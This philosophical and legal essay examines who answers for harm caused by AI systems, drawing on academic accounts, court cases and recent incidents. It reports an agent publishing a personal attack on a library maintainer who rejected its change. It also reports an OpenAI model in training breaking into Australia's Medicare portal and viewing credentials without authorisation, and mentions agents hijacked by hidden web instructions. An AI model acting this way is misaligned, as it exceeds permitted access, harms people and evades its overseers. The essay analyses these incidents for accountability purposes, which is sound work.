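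The reply doesn't work when taking the risk was reasonable. In another of Matthias's examples, a program checks for lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist. Its programmer has designed it to miss fewer tumours at the risk of more false alarms. If it wrongly tells a healthy woman that she has cancer, neither the programmer nor her clinic seems to be at fault, but it isn't obvious that anyone needs to be. Matthias himself says that nobody is responsible when a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and that society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. A public fund could compensate the woman in the same way, though she might still want someone to explain what happened, which a payment wouldn't do.

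### Too many people to ask

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argued in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that the real difficulty is that so many people are responsible. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks this is because the driver owes the child's family an answer. On his account, people are answerable for a harm, even if they did nothing wrong, when they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

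The argument for this borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so the next best thing he can do is face the family, tell them what happened and assure them that he had taken care. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because he thinks people are answerable only for harms that reflect their judgement, and this harm doesn't reflect the driver's.

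Kiener then gives an example about a self-driving car. Carol writes software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it, and both had a duty to guard against accidents, so both are answerable. So are any testers, regulators and designers whose work contributed. Adding more people doesn't divide responsibility into smaller shares, though it may affect how strongly each person is obliged to answer. But people who would have caused the crash, but didn't, are not answerable for it. If Carol had instead built a faulty backup system that never came into operation because Dan's settings had already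 made the car speed up, only Dan would have to answer.

This creates a different problem. The victims can't question hundreds of people, but it would be arbitrary and unfair to pick out a few.

Kiener's inference from the driver's callousness is open to doubt. A host who shrugged off a guest's fatal heart attack at a dinner party would also be callous, despite having done nothing to cause it. Kiener could reply that the host owes the family sympathy, whereas the driver owes them an account of what he did. That seems right for the driver, but such an account becomes less valuable as the chain between the person and the harm gets longer. For example, a tester who ran all the right tests five years before a crash has little to tell the family.

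Kiener also challenges people who believe in the gap to explain why anyone would need blame once there was a fair way to demand answers. He accepts that blame is appropriate when the answers reveal a fault. But a company might become very good at explaining its accidents without having fewer of them, and the prospect of blame gives it a reason to prevent them.

#### Stepping forward

Someone could solve the problem of whom to ask by volunteering. In 2022, Kiener argued that people involved in building or using an AI system can make themselves answerable for harm it causes by declaring that they are, much as people bind themselves by promising. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now replies that many of these people are already answerable. When one of them steps forward, she gives the victims permission to turn to her, so it isn't unfair to her when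 they do.

A declaration of this kind can't make anyone blameworthy. If a surgical robot makes an error that nobody could have prevented, a hospital director who says "blame me" has still done nothing wrong. Victims also can't count on anyone to volunteer, unless certain jobs require people to accept this role.

Kiener's replies don't depend on whether the machine could own its acts, because Carol, Dan and the hospital director would be answerable either way. Löhr's proposal to extend responsibility to chatbots does depend on it, at least for answerability, because a chatbot can answer for what it did only if it can give its reasons and revise them. Granting that a machine owns its acts may weaken the reply about the zookeeper, by reducing the blame on the people who deployed the machine. A shop that carefully chose a clerk who turned out to be a thief is less to blame for the theft than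 a shop that left its till open. If Robin were a fully responsible agent, the shop could likewise say that it had chosen Robin carefully.

### Answering to a forum

Knowing who is responsible doesn't guarantee that anyone can make them answer. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

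Bodies other than courts can serve as the forum. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives the example of Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the English king's power. Twenty-five barons were to make sure the king kept its terms. Any four could bring him a complaint and demand that he put it right, and if he refused, the barons could use force. Kun argues that accountability requires sanctions, because an actor that faces no consequences can ignore the forum's questions. For AI, the forum might be a manager reviewing a developer's work, a regulator, a group that publishes audits, or voters judging a government's AI policy. Kun adds a final step, in which someone changes the AI system, because the purpose is to protect people in future.

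Despite Kun's title, the party that answers in this scheme is normally a developer or company, which the forum asks about the AI. The scheme can therefore work even if no AI system can own what it does. But companies know far more than the forum does, and powerful ones can refuse to cooperate. Makers of networking equipment submit it for testing because nobody would buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that worked with only some devices. Car owners accept inspections because the law requires them. Kun thinks that neither market nor legal pressure is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. Matthias also came to emphasise power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

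Nguyen and colleagues are more pessimistic. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with people who work on AI to identify nine conditions under which they think accountability is impossible.

| Condition | What prevents accountability |
|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | So many people, firms or sub-agents contribute that none answers for the result |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue, fine or imprison the actor at the centre of the case |
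| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people building the system don't know them |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain the outcome or trace it to a particular decision |
| Moral incapacity | The actor can't understand blame or learn from a penalty |
| Temporal rationalization | The system acts too fast for oversight, or knowledge of it fades over time |
| Accountability displacement | People shift blame to others, to users or to the AI |
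| Ideological rationalization | People describe AI as inevitable or beyond human control |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Firms put speed or profit before accountability |

The conditions can reinforce one another. For example, when many firms supply parts of a system, errors are harder to trace and each firm can more easily blame another.

Nguyen and colleagues divided the nine conditions into 20 more specific ones and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent offered a change to matplotlib, a popular library for drawing graphs. When a volunteer who maintains the library rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had accounts in the name of an apparently human coding specialist, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The volunteer estimated that about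 a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

Nguyen and colleagues limit their claim of impossibility to cases where the arrangement of people, systems and institutions stays the same. A legislature can change that arrangement by clarifying an unclear rule, and a platform can change it by requiring agents' operators to register. The nine conditions are more useful as a checklist than as proof that nobody can be accountable. The figure of 17 out of 20 doesn't measure how serious the problem is, since one severe condition may matter more than several mild ones. An AI system's moral incapacity is an obstacle only if the system itself has to answer.

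### What the law already does

Courts and legislatures have dealt with some of these cases without deciding what an AI system is. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot's reply linked to another page of the website, which said the airline didn't give this discount after the journey. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including a chatbot.

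The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

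The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. The tribunal therefore didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had promised him anything. If Robin promised a customer a refund that the shop's policy forbade, and she lost money by relying on that promise, she could make a similar claim against the shop. But other courts don't have to follow the decision.

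Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The manufacturer in Matthias's lift example relied on the lift being unpredictable, so a manufacturer could still use much of that argument to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

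The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further for some kinds of harm. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't at fault. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. If technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect, or its link to the damage, once the claimant has shown that what is to be presumed is likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

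So a manufacturer will often have to pay for an error that nobody there could have predicted. It can avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove that defence. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt recover his fare. It also doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame, and the woman with the wrong diagnosis might receive compensation from a company that had done nothing wrong.

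### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model entered a non-public part of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, according to Dinheiro Vivo's Portuguese news report *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. OpenAI was training and evaluating the model internally and had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it ran commands on the government's system, looked at internal files, credentials and statistics, and saved files there, all without authorisation. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model saw patients' records.

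OpenAI learnt of the breach in August, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It was reviewing its training runs at the time because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It told the Australian government by emailing a publicly available address on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and at least ten days after it found out.

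On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* in the Australian technology magazine Information Age. He also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. Asked why nobody had gone directly to ministers, he said staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

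The model caused the breach, since its commands opened the files. It is less clear whether the breach is attributable to it. A system that looks for another way in when it can't find what it needs may be showing a disposition it would also show elsewhere. But OpenAI was still training this model, so the disposition may not have lasted. The inquiry couldn't question the run that broke in, and any later explanation from the model might be a reconstruction. A log of what it did and wrote at the time would be better evidence of whether it had registered that the files were closed to it.

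OpenAI could defend itself over the breach with a version of Matthias's argument. Nobody had told the model to break in, and Kwon called the breach accidental. However, OpenAI chose the task, gave the model the means to reach outside websites, and decided how closely to watch it. The company has since begun to monitor training in real time, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. Kwon said this had let it report another hack to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. So closer monitoring was probably possible in June. Whether OpenAI was negligent in not having it depends on what the company should have expected by then.

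There is no responsibility gap for the delay in telling the government. By August, people at OpenAI knew the model had entered the portal, and they could have told the government the same day. They decided to wait, and the model had no part in that decision. An account that mentions only a "rogue agent" leaves out this decision, where human responsibility is clearest.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, may also have something to answer for, because it had a duty to protect the portal. Kwon suggested, perhaps rightly, that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. But on Kiener's view the agency's share doesn't reduce OpenAI's, just as a homeowner's weak lock doesn't excuse a burglar.

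The inquiry was a forum in Bovens's sense. It obtained explanations from OpenAI, and its chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Kwon. The public criticism was itself a mild sanction, and further consequences may follow. At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI said it would welcome a reporting requirement. Without one, the forum depends on the company to disclose that an incident has happened.

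### Finding the operator

A victim who notices an agent may not know whose it is. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) explains that the victim can see what the agent did, while the company that hosts the model has records connecting each use of the model to a customer's account, so neither can match the agent's actions to an account without the other. Hugging Face detected the July attack and began to investigate it, while OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in one of its own evaluations. It became clear whose agents were responsible only when the two investigations connected.

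Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, should be able to ask the company hosting an agent's model to match the agent's activity to an account. They report that their method reliably identified the right session in tests with agents that sent messages, browsed the web and carried out cyber tasks. The method could have shortened the search for the operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib volunteer if a company hosted that agent's model, but it doesn't cover models that people run on their own computers.

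Finding the account gives the victim someone to question, which is what Arbel and colleagues mean by thin identification, but it doesn't settle who is to blame. The account holder may have directed the agent to cause harm, set it up carelessly, or taken reasonable care and still had it hijacked by instructions hidden in a web page. Tracing also has to start from activity that someone has noticed, so it wouldn't have helped Services Australia, which learnt of the breach from OpenAI.

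### Should the system itself be liable?

Some agents may have no identifiable operator. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They suggest giving such agents a limited form of legal personhood, which they regard as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. Property law already separates the right to use a piece of land from the right to sell it. Similarly, a society could allow an agent to make contracts and subject it to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that the river was conscious. A court that ruled against an agent could seize its money or have its software stopped.

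Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, had already proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense, meant to avoid the question of whether they have minds.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who also worked on the A-corp proposal, give a different reason for legal standing in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Their concern is future systems that have their own goals and are powerful enough to threaten people. The law now treats an AI system as property that its owner may switch off or alter at will. A powerful system might therefore do best by attacking first, and people who expected this would have reason to attack it first too. If such systems could make enforceable contracts and own property, both sides could gain from long-term trade and would lose those gains if they fought. The argument depends on the system keeping what it earns. If its developer controls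 the money, the other party is in effect trading with the developer, and the system has little to lose from a conflict.

The main objection to legal standing is that firms could use it to avoid paying for harm. Nguyen and colleagues found that companies already shift blame through disclaimers and terms of service, and that people who see an AI as humanlike may blame it for what its makers are responsible for. Legal personhood could make this shift legally binding.

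Making only the agent liable could lead a firm to deploy an agent it would otherwise hold back. Suppose a firm expects to earn £50,000 by deploying an agent that has a 1% chance of causing £10 million of damage. If the firm has to pay for any damage, its expected cost is 0.01 × £10,000,000 = £100,000, so it would lose £50,000 on average by deploying the agent. Now suppose that only the agent is liable, and the firm gives it £200,000 to meet claims. The most the firm can lose is £200,000, so its expected cost falls to £2,000 and it deploys the agent. The risk to the public is unchanged, but if the damage occurs, £9.8 million of the victims' claims will go unpaid.

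Leibo and colleagues compare AI agents with ships, which suggests part of the solution. Seizing a ship helps a claimant because ships are valuable, whereas a copied program may be worth nothing. The law could therefore require an agent to hold enough money or insurance before it acts. In the example, insurance against the full £10 million would cost at least £100,000 on average, so the firm would again have reason not to deploy the agent.

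The objection is strongest when a known company is behind the agent, while Leibo and colleagues make their best case for standing when there is no such company. A legislature could therefore let victims claim against an agent's assets without releasing anyone else from liability for the harm. The person harmed by the ownerless agent could then claim against its assets, and Air Canada would still have had to pay Moffatt even if its chatbot had been a legal person.
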